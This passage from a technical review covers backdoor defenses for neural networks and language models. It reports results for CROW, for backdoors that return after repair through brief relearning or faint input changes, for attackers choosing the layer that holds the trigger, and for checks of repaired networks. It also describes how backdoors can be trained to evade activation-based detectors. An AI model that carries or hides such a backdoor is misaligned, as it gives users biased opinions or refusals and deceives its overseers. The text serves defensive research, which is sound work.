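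A small disturbance at the input can grow from layer to layer. If every layer enlarges it by a factor of 1.2, it is about 340 times as large after 32 layers. If the factor stays close to 1, the disturbance stays small, which limits the trigger's effect. Information about the trigger may remain, so a probe might still find it after the repair.

The table shows averages over five attacks. The backdoors made the models either give biased opinions or refuse harmless requests.

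| Model and backdoor | ASR, no defense | ASR, ordinary retraining | ASR, *CROW* | MT-Bench, no defense | MT-Bench, ordinary retraining | MT-Bench, *CROW* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, opinions | 57% | 30% | 2% | 2.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90% | 63% | 7% | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, opinions | 53% | 43% | 2% | 3.4 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85% | 78% | 2% | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

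*CROW* removed far more of the backdoors than ordinary retraining on the same number of clean examples, but left the models somewhat less helpful. Its worst result in these four groups was on a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B that used several trigger parts together, where the ASR fell only from 82% to 25%.

Doubling the weight of the penalty from 5.5 to 11 in a model that writes code reduced the ASR from 0.9% to zero, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.0 to 3.2. Min, Pham and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method might train a backdoor with smoother changes, but they did not test this.

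Newer defenses for language models use what backdoors have in common. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to unlearn one backdoor can also neutralize others, which could help against triggers the defender doesn't know. *Backdoor Collapse* proposes planting known backdoors in a suspect model, so that their activations cluster with those of any unknown backdoor. Neither method requires the defender to know at which layer the model recognizes the unknown trigger.

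### Backdoors that return after a repair

A low ASR right after a repair may not last. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired backdoored networks, then briefly trained them and a network that had never had a backdoor on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. A clean network learns little from so few poisoned images, so a rapid rise in a repaired network's ASR suggests that part of the original backdoor has survived.

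These are averages over four attacks on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning:

| Network | ASR before relearning | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 3% |
| Repaired by pruning neurons (ANP) | 1.5% | 84% |
| Repaired by feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 94% |
| Repaired by adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 2.9% | 98% |
| Repaired with reconstructed triggers (BTI-DBF) | 1.5% | 92% |
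| Repaired with the real trigger and correct labels | 1.3% | 2% |
| Repaired by path-aware minimization | 2.2% | 5% |

Feature shift tuning had one of the lowest attack success rates before relearning and one of the highest afterward. For BadNets, five poisoned images fully restored the backdoor.

The backdoor can also return without any change to the weights. Min, Qin and colleagues trained a generator to add faint, image-specific changes to triggered images, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) of repaired networks by an average of 66 percentage points. These changes had little effect on images without the trigger or on a clean network. The repaired networks evidently kept some ability to distinguish triggered images.

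Depth alone doesn't explain the relapses, because the backdoor also returned after feature shift tuning, which changes every layer. The repair that lasted differed in its data. It used clean images with the real trigger added and the correct labels kept.

Min, Qin and colleagues explain the difference by how far a repair moves the weights away from the backdoored ones. They mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions:

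W_t = (1 − t)·W_backdoored + t·W_repaired

At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its backdoored and repaired values. For the repair that used the real trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. At a point where this repair's ASR was still 2% or less, the ASR for the other repairs had already risen above 20%.

Path-aware minimization builds on this result. At each training step, it moves the weights part of the way back towards the backdoored network, computes the gradient there, and applies this gradient to the current weights. The repair therefore also has to work for weights closer to the backdoored ones. The method uses reconstructed triggers because the defender doesn't have the real one. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

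A repair confined to the last layers leaves every earlier weight as the attacker trained it. If backdoors return after whole-network repairs because those repairs move the weights too little, they probably return at least as easily after a late repair, because further training only has to rebuild the readout. Min, Qin and colleagues didn't test repairs limited to late layers. They also left language models to future work, so their results don't show whether the repairs in *BEEAR* and *CROW* last. Subtracting a backdoor vector while the model runs doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor returns as soon as the subtraction stops.

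### Attackers can choose the layer

A defender who always repairs the same layers can miss a backdoor that an attacker has placed in other layers. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) showed in *Regula Sub-rosa* that an attacker can tie a trigger to a chosen internal layer of a network that other people will later adapt to their own tasks. People who adapt a network often retrain only its last layer or last few layers, so the part of the backdoor in the earlier layers survives.

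In one test, a face-recognition network with 16 layers recognized the trigger at layer 14. Retraining only the layers after it left the backdoor working, but retraining any earlier layer as well reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Fine-pruning did not help because accuracy fell below 12% before the backdoor was gone.

The defender doesn't know which layer the attacker chose. Retraining all 16 layers would be the safe option, but accuracy fell as more layers were retrained, because the amount of training data stayed the same. Yao and colleagues suggest estimating the earliest layer that a realistic attacker could use and retraining from there.

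Deeper retraining doesn't work against every backdoor. Retraining all layers of ResNet-18 left an average attack success rate of 74% at low poisoning rates. Other experiments confirm that attackers can choose from a wide range of depths. Khilar planted backdoors in language models with frozen early layers, Masiak and colleagues trained one into a single late layer, and attackers can evade early exits by poisoning the shallow layers.

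### Checks for a repaired network

A repair should lower the attack success rate (ASR), but the measurement has to count every form of the backdoored behavior, not just one exact output. For a refusal backdoor, this means counting every refusal of a harmless request. For an image classifier, the share of triggered images that return to their correct class is more informative than the share no longer classified as "dog".

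Comparing a repaired network's clean accuracy only with that of the backdoored network can be misleading. The backdoored network may already be worse than the network it came from, as in some of the models that Zeng and colleagues repaired, so a small improvement can still leave a poor model. For language models, one helpfulness score isn't enough. Zeng and colleagues caution that MT-Bench mostly measures style and may miss damage to reasoning.

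A probe can test whether the trigger signal remains after a repair. If probes detect the trigger much more accurately in the repaired network than in a matching network that was never backdoored, the repair has probably left part of the detector in place.

Finding no difference between a network's activations on triggered and clean inputs doesn't prove that it has stopped recognizing the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers defeated activation-based defenses by training the backdoor to make the two kinds of input hard to tell apart.

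The last check is whether the repaired network relearns the backdoor faster than a clean network learns it. The researcher trains both on the same few poisoned examples and compares how quickly the ASR rises. The number of examples must be small, because with too many the clean network learns the backdoor as well. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Min, Qin and colleagues used five poisoned images because ten would have raised the clean network's ASR significantly.

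All of these checks except clean accuracy require the trigger. Researchers can use them to compare repair methods on backdoors they planted themselves, but a defender without the trigger can't run them directly.
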